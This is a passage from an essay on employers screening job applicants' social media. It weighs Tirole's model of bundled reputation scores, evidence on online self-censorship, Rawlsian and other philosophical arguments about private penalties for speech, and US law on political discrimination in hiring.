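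Each person in the model chooses whether to behave well towards others and whether to conform to the authority's views. People who behave well lose $c$ and give others a benefit $e$. They also get satisfaction $ve$, where $v$ measures how much they care about others. People who disagree with the authority lose $\theta$ by conforming. Everyone wants strangers to think well of their character and offer them work or trade. Strangers do not care about one another's politics, and they see only what the authority publishes.

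If the authority publishes the two kinds of behaviour separately, nobody looks at the political record, and people conform only if they already agree. If it gives a good rating only to those who both behave well and conform, a person who disagrees will still do both when

$$ve - c + \nu(\hat{v}_1 - \hat{v}_0) \geq \theta$$

Here $\hat{v}_1$ and $\hat{v}_0$ are the reputations that come with a good and a bad rating, and $\nu$ is how much reputation matters. Suppose behaving well costs someone $1,000 more than the satisfaction they get from it, and a good rating brings them $6,000 in extra work. They will give up their political voice if it is worth less than $5,000 to them, even though no one who hires them objects to their politics.

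People who value their political voice more than a good rating forgo the rating, and then have no reason to behave well either. A bad rating also carries less stigma, because it may mean only that the person is a dissenter. Under Tirole's assumptions, bundling political conformity with good behaviour in one rating therefore reduces good behaviour as well as dissent, and an authority will do it only if it cares enough about conformity to accept less good behaviour.

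Bundling works among strangers, because people who deal with each other regularly already know who is reliable and ignore the score. Employers and applicants are usually strangers, so this kind of pressure works well in hiring. A reference from Martin's last manager would weaken it, since the bank could then judge his work separately from his posts.

The people who read the score must also be unable to tell which behaviour lowered it. Today's social media reports mostly don't meet this condition, because Fama and Ferretly show the employer each flagged item with a label. A manager who sees that the only flag concerns politics can disregard it. The pressure on applicants returns if the employer reads only the number of flags, or rejects everyone with a flag.

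Although the components must be hidden, Tirole argues that people must know how the authority calculates the score. If an authority could rate people however it liked, it might punish its opponents. Strangers would then learn nothing from the rating about anyone's reliability, and would stop consulting it. Vague criteria can still deter, because applicants who don't know the criteria will hold back as long as they believe employers rely on the report, and employers who pay for reports presumably do.

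### Whether competing vendors would leave politics out

Tirole argues that an authority can bundle political information into its ratings only if it has a monopoly on rating people. Competing private raters would leave that information out, because their customers want to know whether someone is reliable and do not care about the person's views on the government. Everyone would then use the private ratings and ignore the official one. Fama's reports, which exclude political affiliations, fit this prediction.

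Ferretly flags political statements even though it competes with Fama. Competition leads screening companies to drop only information that customers don't want, and the construction blacklist and the experiments on union members and party supporters suggest that some employers want this information.

Tirole recognises that his argument rests on an assumption about the customers. He writes that people in "a well-functioning workplace" care whether colleagues are competent, friendly and obliging, whatever their politics or religion. He allows that this may be less true outside work and trade, where people may enjoy the company of like-minded others. But participants in the earlier survey experiment on American partisans still showed such preferences when they judged job applicants, so workplaces may differ less from social life than he assumes.

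If employers want to know applicants' politics, a vendor can report them openly instead of bundling them into a combined score. Applicants will then feel the penalty directly, as in the simple model of $b$ and $V$. Bundling adds pressure from employers who do not care about politics but rely on the combined score.

A private rater may also bundle for its own benefit. In Tirole's example, the travel site Booking.com ranks hotels partly by whether they pay its fees on time, which matters much more to Booking.com than to a traveller. A screening vendor could similarly give lower scores to people who criticise it, although there is no evidence that any vendor does this.

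### Guilt by association

Tirole extends the model to a score that depends on people's associations. People first choose whether to conform, then whom to associate with, and a tie forms only if both sides want it. A person gets a bad rating for behaving badly, dissenting, or having a tie to a dissenter.

Anyone who wants a good rating has to avoid dissenters, even those they like or could learn from. Suppose 100 people would all know one another without the screening. Sixty are working for a good rating, 20 are dissenters, and the other 20 conform but have given up on a good rating, so they associate with everyone. The screening cuts the ties between the first two groups, which number $60 \times 20 = 1{,}200$, each of which is a loss to two people.

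The threat of losing social ties pushes more people to conform, but the policy can also fail completely. If people value their ties enough and expect everyone else to dissent, earning a good rating would mean cutting themselves off from almost everyone, so nobody tries. Tirole shows that universal conformity and universal dissent can both be stable under the same conditions. In the published version, *Digital dystopia* (2021), he concludes that bundling and guilt by association work best where social ties are weak and people are politically docile.

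Sullivan & Cromwell's screening of protesters worked like the third stage of this model, because applicants could face scrutiny for what others at the same protest had said. Anyone who wanted a job there would have had reason to avoid the demonstration, and perhaps also to avoid friends who posted pictures of it. Tirole also mentions a commercial version, a method of assessing credit that Facebook patented in 2012 and that could use the credit scores of a person's friends.

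Martin's tie is to a group of parents who know about epilepsy. If he leaves, he and the other parents can no longer advise each other. Parents looking for work are the most likely to leave, and as the group keeps losing them, it becomes less useful to everyone who stays.

### What people say they do

Careers advisers encourage students to expect a large penalty. In *The job you just lost was decided before you even applied* (2026), Central Washington University's careers service tells them that "One post can outweigh your entire resume." It points to people who lost jobs over posts about Charlie Kirk's death, but they were employees, not applicants. In most of the hiring experiments, the average penalty for an affiliation was a few percentage points, so a student who takes the warning literally will probably set $\tilde{\Delta}$ too high. However, an employer who reads a post may react more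 strongly than the average suggests.

In a 2025 Harris Poll for the American Staffing Association, 44% of working American adults thought an active personal social media presence was more likely to hurt a career than help it, and 37% thought the opposite (*44% of Working Americans See Active Personal Social Media Presence as Career Risk*). Among the youngest workers, 51% thought it helped.

Zety's *Gen Z Digital Boundaries Report* gives a more dramatic figure, with 95% of more than 900 young employees saying they had avoided posting their real opinions because it could hurt their careers. This figure is hard to interpret because it counts someone who held back once in five years the same as someone who never posts an opinion. In addition, 90% of the sample said they had already suffered some consequence at work for a post, which seems too high for young employees in general. The two surveys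 do not necessarily conflict, since a person can believe that having a lively account helps but posting candid opinions on it hurts.

In an undated survey of job candidates by Paychex, a payroll company, 57% said they had made profiles private, 20% had deleted photos of heavy partying, and 19% had removed or corrected posts with bad spelling or grammar. Because these are reports of past actions, they are more informative than opinions about risk. But correcting a spelling mistake does not restrict anyone's freedom of speech, and the figures do not show how many people removed a political opinion or left a group.

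The best-known survey of intentions concerns surveillance and legal threats, not hiring. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports how 1,212 American internet users, recruited in March 2014, said they would react to hypothetical situations. 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics after receiving a personal legal threat about something they had done online. 62% said the same about government surveillance, with about a third of them answering "much less likely", and 39% said it about a vaguely worded law against cyberbullying.

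The low figure for the vague law is some evidence that vagueness is not what deters people most. A threat addressed to one person makes punishment seem more certain, and certainty also raises $\tilde{\Delta}$. The situations differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of vagueness or certainty. Penney also found that people expected to hold back after learning that someone else in their network had received a legal threat. Publicity about a few dismissals could affect applicants in the same way.

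Penney's respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and people who say they would be more careful may forget the next day. One situation involved surveillance by companies, but personal threats and government surveillance consistently had the strongest effects. The 62% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many applicants would censor themselves because a private employer might look.

### What people have been seen to do

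The first strong evidence of changed behaviour came after a leak in June 2013 revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney analysed more than 81 million views of 48 Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects and found that traffic dropped significantly after the news. He recounts the study in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a chapter of a later book. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries.

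These studies recorded what people actually did, but they compared one period with another, so other events in the same weeks could have contributed to the changes. They measured reading and searching rather than public posting. An employer cannot normally see which Wikipedia articles an applicant reads, and people may change their public posts more or less than their private searches.

Studies of posting have mixed results. Daymude and colleagues cite research on Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics after a new national security law. A survey of 504 Hong Kong residents before and after the law found no direct effect on political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government feared the law more, but that fear was associated with tighter privacy settings and more political engagement.

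In Germany, researchers examined over 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages around the time a law against online hate speech took effect. The share of comments that disappeared rose slightly for two months, but people did not write fewer comments or change their tone. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) lists these two null results beside the Wikipedia and Google studies.

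Their own experiment used random assignment to account for other events. Over six weeks in 2023, they sent 19 prompts to 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland, each time choosing at random whether to show the person an account of how organisations automatically collect and analyse people's online traces. After seeing one, people felt less comfortable than usual about sharing opinions, looking for information and disclosing personal details online. But people who saw more of these accounts were not clearly less comfortable overall than people who saw fewer. This suggests that people react to a reminder, but the reaction soon fades unless something renews it.

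Festic and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt but did not record what they posted, so the experiment shows a cause of discomfort without showing whether it led people to post less. Daoust-Braun and colleagues (2026) report that most Swiss internet users say they hold back online at least occasionally. In an earlier conference paper, Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer (2025) describe the chilling effects that researchers have measured as "often small", which is compatible with the later finding if many people hold back a little.

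None of these researchers followed job applicants. A hiring check could have a larger effect than mass surveillance because the applicant knows roughly when the employer will look, has a specific job to lose, and can quickly delete posts beforehand. The effect could also be smaller, because many people are not looking for work and have no particular employer to fear. The best existing evidence makes it likely that some applicants censor themselves, but does not show how many or how much.

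### Why an empty profile can look suspicious

An applicant who fears a check could delete their online history, but employers can draw conclusions from its absence too. In a 2015 CareerBuilder survey reported by SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, 35% of employers said they were less likely to interview someone they could not find online. More recently, Vinda Souza of RefAssured, a company that verifies applicants, told the Wall Street Journal that when someone clearly once had an online presence and suddenly does not, it "would invite inquiry", as the Cyprus Mail reports. A newer reason for suspicion is that people who invent an identity to get a job often have little history behind it.

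An employer can reasonably suspect an applicant who has no social media accounts. Suppose 10% of applicants have posted something for which an employer would reject them, and half of those delete all their accounts. Suppose also that one in twenty of the other 90% has no accounts. Then 5% of all applicants have deleted everything to hide something, and 4.5% have no accounts for an innocent reason. An employer who finds no accounts would be right to think that the applicant has more likely than not posted something objectionable, compared with a one-in-ten chance among all applicants. Because some applicants delete their accounts to hide posts, suspicion also falls on those who were hiding from a stalker or never cared for social media, and on those who deleted a lawful opinion that the employer would have been wrong to penalise.

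Applicants in Nüß's experiment did no worse when their email signature left out a Twitter account, which is some evidence that a missing account does little harm. But employers had no reason to wonder whether those applicants had deleted an account. The CareerBuilder figure has other weaknesses, since it records what employers said they would do and is more than ten years old.

If both opinions and empty profiles count against an applicant, the safest course is to keep an account and fill it with inoffensive posts. The account without union posts in Nüß's experiment was like this, and it took him 13 months to build. Martin would find this harder, because copies of the arguments he had deleted might survive.

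## Whether a private employer's screening violates a basic liberty

If Martin deletes his arguments about disability benefits to please the bank, he gives up some of his speech. But people give up many things to get jobs, so this alone doesn't show that the bank has violated his freedom of speech. Anyone supplying the argument that Khan and colleagues left out has to explain how a private company can violate a liberty at all, and why refusing to hire someone would do so.

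### Rawls's principles and the single firm

Rawls wrote his two principles for the basic structure of society, which he defined as the way the major institutions "fit together into one system" and distribute rights, duties and advantages (quoted in Gabriel, 2022, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*). The basic structure includes the constitution, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family, but it does not obviously include a bank's policy on social media checks.

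Rawls says in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that his principles of justice do not apply directly to the internal affairs of firms, trade unions, churches or universities. They only have to stay within the limits that just institutions set for everyone. A church, for example, may excommunicate heretics but may not burn them. Turning Martin down looks much more like excommunicating a heretic than burning one.

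But a job is harder to live without than a church, so a defender of Khan and colleagues can point to the combined effect of employers' decisions. Rawls had a similar reason for regulating the basic structure. Gabriel explains that unregulated market transactions can, over time, leave some people so badly off that they have to take whatever the powerful offer. Similarly, if one employer rejects critics of the government, they can still work elsewhere, but if nearly every employer did so, they would have to keep quiet or go without work.

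In the earlier example of five employers, suppose that only one of them lowers an applicant's chance from 80% to 30% for a post about disability, and that all five decide independently. Someone who posts then has a chance of at least one offer of

$$1 - 0.2^4 \times 0.7 = 99.89\%$$

compared with 99.97% for someone who does not. The gap was 50 points when all five followed one vendor's verdict.

Rawls also expected the state to protect liberties against private people. According to *A Theory of Justice*, a person has a basic liberty only if the government and other people have a legal duty not to obstruct its use. A state that never censored anyone but let gangs beat up speakers would not have secured freedom of speech. A legislature likewise decides whether employers may reject people for their opinions, and its decision belongs to the basic structure even if no single firm's policy does.

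This reply works, but only as a complaint against Martin's society, which fails him if its laws let employers shut out people with his opinions. It doesn't show that this particular bank has violated his liberty, just as a single employer who pays low wages doesn't violate Rawls's principle about the least advantaged. Martin does have a weaker complaint against the bank. Rawls thought that individuals have a duty to help bring about just arrangements that do not yet exist, provided the burden on them is small. If firms share that duty, Martin's complaint has some force, because leaving politics out of a background check is a very small burden for a bank.

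The reply also depends on facts about the labour market. Most of the hiring experiments found average penalties of a few percentage points, which is far from exclusion, though the British construction blacklist came much closer to it.

### Writers who apply Rawls to algorithms

Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that some algorithms are now part of the basic structure, both because they increasingly determine how people's past choices affect their later opportunities and because they can have a "profound and pervasive impact" on a person's prospects. His examples come mostly from welfare, credit, and criminal justice, though he also mentions opaque hiring software. By this reasoning, a vendor whose software decided applications at thousands of firms would more plausibly be part of the basic structure than one bank's screening would.

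Gabriel concludes from Rawls's first principle that public institutions must apply their rules evenly, whether through people or machines. He also concludes that privacy may belong among the basic liberties, because Rawls allowed the list to depend partly on a society's technology. Gabriel does not discuss penalties for speech or membership, so Khan and colleagues apply the first principle more broadly than he does.

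Other writers have used different parts of Rawls's theory. Katell (2020), in *Reflections on Algorithmic Reputation*, adapts it to judge the computer profiling of people's worth and risk, using HireVue, a video interview company, as his hiring example. He concludes that in a just society this profiling must be transparent, accountable and respectful of persons. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* states that Rawls's first principle takes precedence over the second, but chooses between fairness tests by their effect on the most vulnerable group, an idea from the second.

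Ulrik Franke objected in 2024 to applying Rawls's rule about the least advantaged to one algorithm at a time. He argued that society as a whole may not satisfy the rule even if every separate decision does. Liberty is different in one respect, because if no employer penalises lawful speech, nobody in society loses work over it. But the converse fails, because one hiring system can penalise speech heavily while people who speak remain almost as likely as anyone else to find work, as the figure of 99.89% shows.

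In *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, Schultz (2026) doubts that any algorithm could meet Rawls's requirements. For Rawls, free people can form and revise their own idea of a good life, and Schultz thinks predicting what they will do is incompatible with treating them as free. If he is right, the bank could not fix its check by removing political posts.

Schultz's objection is too broad, because a human recruiter who reads an old post and expects trouble is also making a prediction. Schultz allows that a decision may be fair if a person can give independent reasons for it, and a recruiter's reasons will often include predictions. His case is stronger against the common practice of rejecting someone for a ten-year-old post, which ignores their capacity to change their mind.

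### Mill and Anderson on power outside the state

One can worry about private penalties for speech without relying on Rawls. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that social stigma did more than the law to suppress opinion in his country. Stigma led people to hide their beliefs but rarely changed them. The rich could ignore it, but people who depended on others' goodwill, he wrote, "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread".

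Mill also defended people's freedom to avoid those they disapprove of. He lists avoidance, along with advice, instruction and persuasion, among the ways society may respond to conduct that concerns only the person who does it. He adds that we may give optional favours to others instead. The bank could say it is merely avoiding Martin. The remark about bread suggests that Mill would have let one bank avoid Martin, who could still earn his living elsewhere, but would have objected if every employer did so.

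In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers literally govern their workers. She defines government as existing wherever some people can give others orders and back them with sanctions. It is private when those who receive the orders have no say in them and no standing to demand that the rulers consider their interests. She compares most American workplaces to small communist dictatorships, in which management owns everything, plans production centrally and punishes disobedience with exile. In the early twentieth century, the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors into workers' homes and paid its five-dollar daily wage only to those who kept their homes clean and did not drink.

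Anderson says most American workers wrongly believe that their boss cannot fire them for what they post on Facebook in their own time. Employers have this power because of employment at will, a legal rule that lets either side end the job for any reason no statute forbids. Jaret's *Envisioning Worker Voice in the Private Government(s) of the Twenty-First Century* stresses Anderson's point that the state helps to create private governments. If so, employers' power over off-duty speech comes partly from the law, which is part of the basic structure.

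Anderson distinguishes three kinds of freedom. People have negative freedom if nobody interferes with them, positive freedom if they have a good range of options, and republican freedom if they are not subject to anyone's arbitrary and unaccountable will. A rule that forbids employers to penalise gay workers takes some negative freedom from employers and gives workers more freedom of all three kinds. She could say the same of a rule that protects political posts.

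Anderson's account fits employees much better than applicants. The bank cannot give Martin orders until it hires him. She compares a dismissed worker to an exile and an applicant to a would-be immigrant, and many people think that a country owes less to would-be immigrants than to its own residents. But she also points out that most people have no realistic alternative to entering one of these dictatorships. They have reason to please employers years before they apply. If the bank hires Martin and has Ferretly read his new posts on a schedule, her argument applies to him directly.

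*Talking About Private Government* (Cetty, 2022) reviews economists' rebuttals to Anderson. A familiar reply to arguments like hers is that employers compete for staff, so a firm that mistreats people will lose them to its rivals. Competition protects Martin if some rivals don't mind his posts, but much less if they all buy the same report and reject everyone it flags.

### When a cost amounts to interference

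A person who loses a job over a post has still published it, and the American law professor Volokh (2022) concedes in *Should the Law Limit Private-Employer-Imposed Speech Restrictions?* that this matters. People threatened with dismissal can speak and then look for other work, whereas people threatened with jail can avoid it only by keeping quiet. But Volokh thinks the threat of dismissal is still powerful. Other work may be hard to find when unemployment is high or few local employers need the person's skills, and the person has to pay rent while looking.

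Rawls's distinction between a liberty and its worth seems to help the employer. In *A Theory of Justice*, he says that poverty and ignorance leave people just as free but make their freedom worth less to them, because they are less able to use it. Two citizens are equally free to publish their opinions even if only one can afford to advertise them. By the same reasoning, Martin is as free as a millionaire to post his opinions, but his freedom is worth less to him because he needs a job.

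But Rawls was writing about the means people have for using a liberty, and a hiring penalty is a charge for using it. A government that fined its critics $500 would be restricting speech, even though anyone could pay the fine and keep speaking. A hiring penalty can be much larger: a post cost an average of $10,000 when five employers shared one vendor. In the same part of the book, Rawls counts the coercive influence of public opinion and social pressure among the constraints that can make a person unfree, though he says he will mostly discuss legal ones.

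The employer has a better objection, which is that a fine takes money people own, while a rejection withholds a job Martin never had. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal would leave someone worse off than they would normally and rightly expect to be. By this test, the bank's policy threatens Martin if applicants can rightly expect employers to consider only their qualifications, but merely sets the terms of an offer if employers may choose on any ground they like.

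A government that denied unemployment benefits to its critics would restrict their speech, even though it took nothing they already had. The difference between taking and withholding therefore does not settle whether the bank's screening violates a basic liberty. That depends on whether Martin is entitled to have the bank disregard his posts, which in turn depends on how much freedom employers should have.

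Even if he has such a claim, not every burden on his speech counts as interference. A bank that makes its staff work evenings leaves them less time to post, whatever they would have written. A penalty that depends on the opinion is more serious, and more so the fewer alternatives the person has. Being rejected by one bank is a nuisance in a city with fifty others, but when the only large employer in a small town rejects someone for his opinions, that is close to what Mill had in mind. Nobody has shown where the threshold lies between these two cases.

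Rawls offers one more reply, which holds even if screening affects only the worth of a liberty. He made an exception for the political liberties, whose worth he wanted to be roughly equal for everyone, so that all citizens have a fair chance to influence political decisions. Fear of employers creates the kind of inequality he wanted to prevent, because it silences people who need wages but not people with private incomes. The exception applies much more clearly to Martin's arguments about benefits than to his photo of a pill box.

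### What employers are free to refuse

Employers have liberties of their own. Kragie (2023) observes that the First Amendment restrains only the American government and can even protect private employers when they hire and fire. Freedom of association is also on Rawls's list of basic liberties, and it includes some freedom to choose one's associates. If Martin and the bank are both defending a basic liberty, the priority of liberty can't be used to decide between them.

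A charity with six staff campaigns for higher disability benefits and needs a spokesperson. The applicant with the most experience has posted for years that the state should abolish disability benefits. Hiring her would make the charity's message hard to believe. Volokh argues that organisations can speak only through people, so they must be able to turn away a speaker whose public statements contradict what they want to say. He applies this to advocacy groups, newspapers, theatres and the people who represent ordinary companies in public. But most employees, such as engineers, accountants and janitors, do not speak for their employer.

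On this reasoning, the type of job matters more than the size of the organisation. The charity has a weaker case for rejecting a bookkeeper over her opinions, and a large bank has a fairly good one for rejecting a chief spokesperson who denounces banks. Martin's job is somewhere in between. He would speak to customers for the bank, and Volokh leaves open whether his argument covers ordinary salespeople. But Martin's views on disability benefits don't conflict with anything the bank tells customers about their accounts.

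The employer's size matters for a different reason. In an office of six, everyone has to deal with everyone else, so choosing a colleague is a little like choosing a flatmate. But the owners of a bank with 20,000 employees will never meet Martin. A big employer's refusal to hire someone also closes off more jobs to that person.

Some employers have strong personal reasons not to associate with someone. Volokh imagines a child of Cuban refugees who does not want to employ an admirer of Che Guevara, and a police officer's widow who does not want to employ people who praise attacks on the police. He sympathises, but notes that the law already overrides reasons as good as these. A Catholic employer may not reject Jehovah's Witnesses, even though their beliefs sharply condemn Catholicism, and no employer may refuse to hire union leaders, even if it reasonably expects them to cost it money. The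 law forbids these refusals largely to protect worship and collective bargaining, and Volokh thinks political speech is valuable enough to protect in the same way.

Volokh thinks the best argument for employers depends on how rarely they penalise speech. The argument is that discrimination laws broke up society-wide patterns of exclusion, but if employers seldom penalise speech, a person rejected by one can find work with another, and a new law would bring lawsuits for little benefit. Volokh says he does not know how often employers penalise speech or how many people this silences. The experiments in Germany and Sweden suggest that penalties for union and party ties are common enough to measure but small on average. This gives the argument real weight for most applicants, but not for those whose applications are all screened by the same vendor.

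Libertarians hold that people own themselves and whatever property they have justly acquired, and that nobody has a right to make someone else trade with them. They therefore reject weighing one side's interests against the other's. In their view, a job is an offer to exchange the employer's money for the worker's time. Martin may refuse to work for the bank because he dislikes its politics, and nobody would say that he had violated its freedom of speech. Libertarians think the bank may likewise refuse to hire Martin because it dislikes his. They can still think the bank petty, boycott it or start a rival that hires the people it rejects, but they deny that the state may force it to hire anyone.

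Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains an answer to the point about many employers acting together. He imagines twenty-six men and twenty-six women who all want to marry and agree about which partners are most desirable. The couples pair off from the top, until the last man and the last woman can marry only each other. Nozick argues that nobody has forced them, because everyone else did what they had a right to do. By the same reasoning, if ten thousand employers each have a right to refuse Martin, their refusals do not add up to a violation of his rights.

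Anderson replies that private property itself restricts freedom. If one person owns a piece of land, seven billion others lose the freedom to use it. Libertarians accept this loss because property makes people richer and more secure. They already trade negative freedom for wider opportunities, so they cannot object in principle to a law that restricts employers for the same reason.

This is a good reply to anyone who defends property by its effect on freedom in general. It doesn't answer Nozick, who would say that nobody had a right to walk across someone else's land, so keeping them off takes away nothing of theirs. A consistent libertarian can therefore reject the liberty argument entirely, but must then also reject laws against racial discrimination by private employers. Volokh notes that many libertarians would accept only a few such laws or none. People who support those laws already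 agree that an employer's freedom has limits, so they need some other reason not to extend those limits to protect applicants' speech.

### Using market power to punish opinions

The philosopher Waheed Hussain thought the answer depends on what a person is trying to achieve with their economic power. In his 2012 article "Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?", he argued that shoppers who simply want good products at low prices may buy as they please, because their choices make markets work to everyone's benefit. But shoppers who use their purchases to change how others behave are doing something like lawmaking, so they must accept some of the limits that bind lawmakers.

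Fink and Schubert's *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* quotes the six conditions he set. The pressure must not deprive anyone of a basic liberty. It must serve a reasonable idea of the common good and concern an issue that the democratic process has not already addressed. A representative and deliberative process must guide it and produce arguments that could support future legislation. The campaign must also aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

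Employers have more economic power than shoppers, so the conditions should apply at least as strongly to them. A firm that rejects protesters to discourage protests would fail several of these conditions. Its managers consult nobody outside the firm, and they penalise people for taking part in the debate that is supposed to settle the issue. A firm that hires on skill alone does nothing wrong, like a shopper who wants a good product.

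Khan and colleagues need to prove that economic pressure can deprive someone of a basic liberty. Hussain's first condition assumes this, so it supports their argument less than it seems to.

Another objection, from Fink and Schubert, is that a person who breaks the conditions could escape blame just by becoming more selfish. One bank might reject Martin to punish his opinions, while another rejects him because it expects customers to complain. Only the first would be at fault on Hussain's account, although Martin loses a job over the same posts either way. They add that motives are a poor guide to effects, since one shopper's boycott may change nothing while millions of people looking for bargains can transform whole towns.

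These objections count heavily against judging an employer by its motive alone. Some philosophers also reject Hussain's starting point. In *Ethical Consumerism*, for example, MacDonald and Barry (2018) defend what they call market vigilantism. Still, Hussain's conditions fit well when a manager rejects applicants so that other people will stop saying something, because the manager is then making a decision that a democracy leaves to its citizens.

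### Posts that anyone can read

Employers often say that applicants have no cause for complaint because they published the posts themselves. The most influential answer comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people share information in particular settings, each with norms about who may pass on what, about whom, to whom and on what terms, so information that isn't private is not automatically open to any use. For example, a patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist, but sending them to the patient's employer would violate the norms of that setting.

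On her view, whether the bank breaks a norm depends on which of Martin's accounts it reads. He put his work history on LinkedIn for employers to read, so the bank breaks no norm by reading it. On Reddit, he discusses his daughter's epilepsy with other parents under a pseudonym. Anyone can open the page, but people post there to help one another, and linking his account to his job application breaks the group's norms. On X, he argues with politicians under his own name. He wants strangers to read those posts, and it is hard to find a norm against the bank reading them.

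Combining someone's posts can breach a norm even when reading any one of them would not. Few people who came across Martin's remarks one at a time would have put together 20 years of them. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Andrei Marmor, who holds that it violates someone's privacy to change their surroundings, without good reason, in a way that greatly reduces their control over what they reveal about themselves. A search that gathers everything a person has written under several names arguably does this.

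An employer could reply that norms change, and that applicants will come to expect these checks if most employers run them. The checks might then pass Nissenbaum's test simply because they had become usual. She foresaw this objection and did not treat existing norms as final. A new practice has to serve the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old norms did. Checks that drive parents out of a support group fail that requirement, however common they become. But applying the requirement depends on agreement about what each setting is for, and employers and applicants may not agree about what X is for.

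Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, also treat background checks partly as a matter of what people owe each other when they handle information. They start from autonomy and ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse the principles behind it. That test applies directly to a single organisation, so it avoids the dispute about Rawls's basic structure. Martin could reasonably endorse a search for threats of violence, but he has no reason to endorse one that counts his opinions about benefits against him.

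None of this shows that the bank may penalise Martin for his posts on X, where his claim to privacy is weakest. Freedom of speech mainly protects what people say in public. If people could be penalised for any opinion they chose to publish, a government could justifiably jail them for writing letters to newspapers. The bank may read Martin's posts because they are public, but it needs a separate justification for penalising him.

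### When the speech is relevant to the job

A sceptic may accept all of this and still think the liberty argument is unnecessary. Formal equality of opportunity already requires employers to choose applicants by relevant qualifications. Martin's opinions about benefits have nothing to do with answering phones, so rejecting him for them is unfair whether or not it also infringes a liberty.

The two arguments give different results when speech does bear on the job. Suppose a man with excellent test scores applies to join the police, and has posted for years that black people are criminals by nature. A police officer must treat people impartially, and defence lawyers could use the posts to discredit his evidence in court. The posts are therefore relevant to his qualifications, and rejecting him for them doesn't violate formal equality of opportunity.

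The man's posts are vile, but they are also political speech, so under the liberty argument the police must justify penalising him for them by turning him down. Rawls allows a society to restrict a basic liberty only to protect other people's liberty. Rejecting the man does this, because police officers can stop, search and arrest people, and freedom from arbitrary arrest is itself one of Rawls's basic liberties. A private security company could give a similar reason for screening its guards. The same reason would not justify rejecting him for a job stacking shelves at night, although his colleagues there could fairly object if he insulted them.

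Suppose he gets the job stacking shelves, someone finds the posts, and customers threaten to boycott the shop. Volokh gives the example of a worker who costs $50,000 a year and brings in $70,000. If anger about the worker's opinions costs the firm another $30,000, it loses $10,000 a year by keeping him. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called traits of this kind "reaction qualifications" because they affect job performance only through other people's responses to them.

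If reaction qualifications (how customers and coworkers respond to a worker) count, formal equality of opportunity permits the firm to drop anyone whose opinions are unpopular enough. Volokh replies that a right to speak only when few people mind is a poor one. Counting these reactions would also reward campaigns to get people fired, because enough anger would make the firing legitimate. He adds that courts do not let an employer refuse to hire women because customers prefer men, so an employer has to bear some losses of this kind. Volokh's comparison does not settle how large a loss a small shop should have to bear.

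Customers' reactions usually count as part of an applicant's qualifications. Shops hire friendly people because customers like them. A believer in formal equality of opportunity could say that customers' hostility to an applicant's political opinions should not count, but would need a reason to treat it differently from their liking for friendliness. The obvious reason is that people should be free to hold and express opinions. Similarly, an employer may be right that a union supporter will help to raise its wage bill, and the objection to rejecting that applicant comes from freedom of association.

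The sceptic is mostly right about Khan and colleagues' example, because a system that guesses whether applicants are disabled already violates formal equality of opportunity. The liberty argument also covers people whom equality of opportunity leaves out, such as the parents who lose Martin's advice but never applied to the bank.

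## What the law protects in the United States, Europe and Britain

The bank can often reject Martin for his opinions without breaking the law, whatever it owes him morally. No general rule in the United States, the European Union or Britain forbids private employers from penalising applicants for lawful speech or membership. Legislators have instead protected specific things, such as union membership, and have often protected employees but not applicants. Some of these rules cover people whom an employer wrongly believes to be disabled or in a union, which matters when employers use software to guess these traits. Other rules regulate the reports that vendors sell but leave employers free to act on them.

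### Political opinions

The First Amendment would apply if a state agency screened Martin, but not if the bank did. In *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), the plaintiffs, one of whom had applied to be a prison guard, challenged a state hiring system that allegedly favoured Republicans. The Supreme Court ruled for them, objecting to "conditioning hiring decisions on political belief and association", as quoted in Lawfare. Public employers may hire on this basis only for jobs that properly require political loyalty.

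A government employer can also violate the First Amendment by acting on a mistaken inference about someone's politics. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police officer collected a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they thought he supported the candidate. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even though he had taken no part in the campaign. Heffernan was already an employee, but the same reasoning should protect an applicant whom an agency rejects because software wrongly attributed a relative's politics to him.

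The federal government has asked job applicants directly about politics. In May 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, announced an essay question for civil service jobs at grade GS-5 and above. Applicants had to explain how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities", according to Protect Democracy's *"Loyalty hiring" is politicizing the civil service* (2025). They also had to name one or two orders or initiatives that were significant to them.

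Three unions sued that November. They argue that the question compels political speech and lets political appointees pick applicants by their views. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor* records that several federal workers gave sworn statements about chilling effects. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires* reports that OPM issued a new memo on the questions and denied that they were "any sort of litmus test".

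On 11 September 2026, federal judge George O'Toole blocked the question while the case continues. The question had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. The order is not a final ruling that the question is unconstitutional. The judge also found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026). People who had already answered may therefore still lose jobs over what they wrote.

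For private employers the answer depends on the state.

| Place | What the law protects | Does it cover applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Political activity and lawful conduct outside work | Yes |
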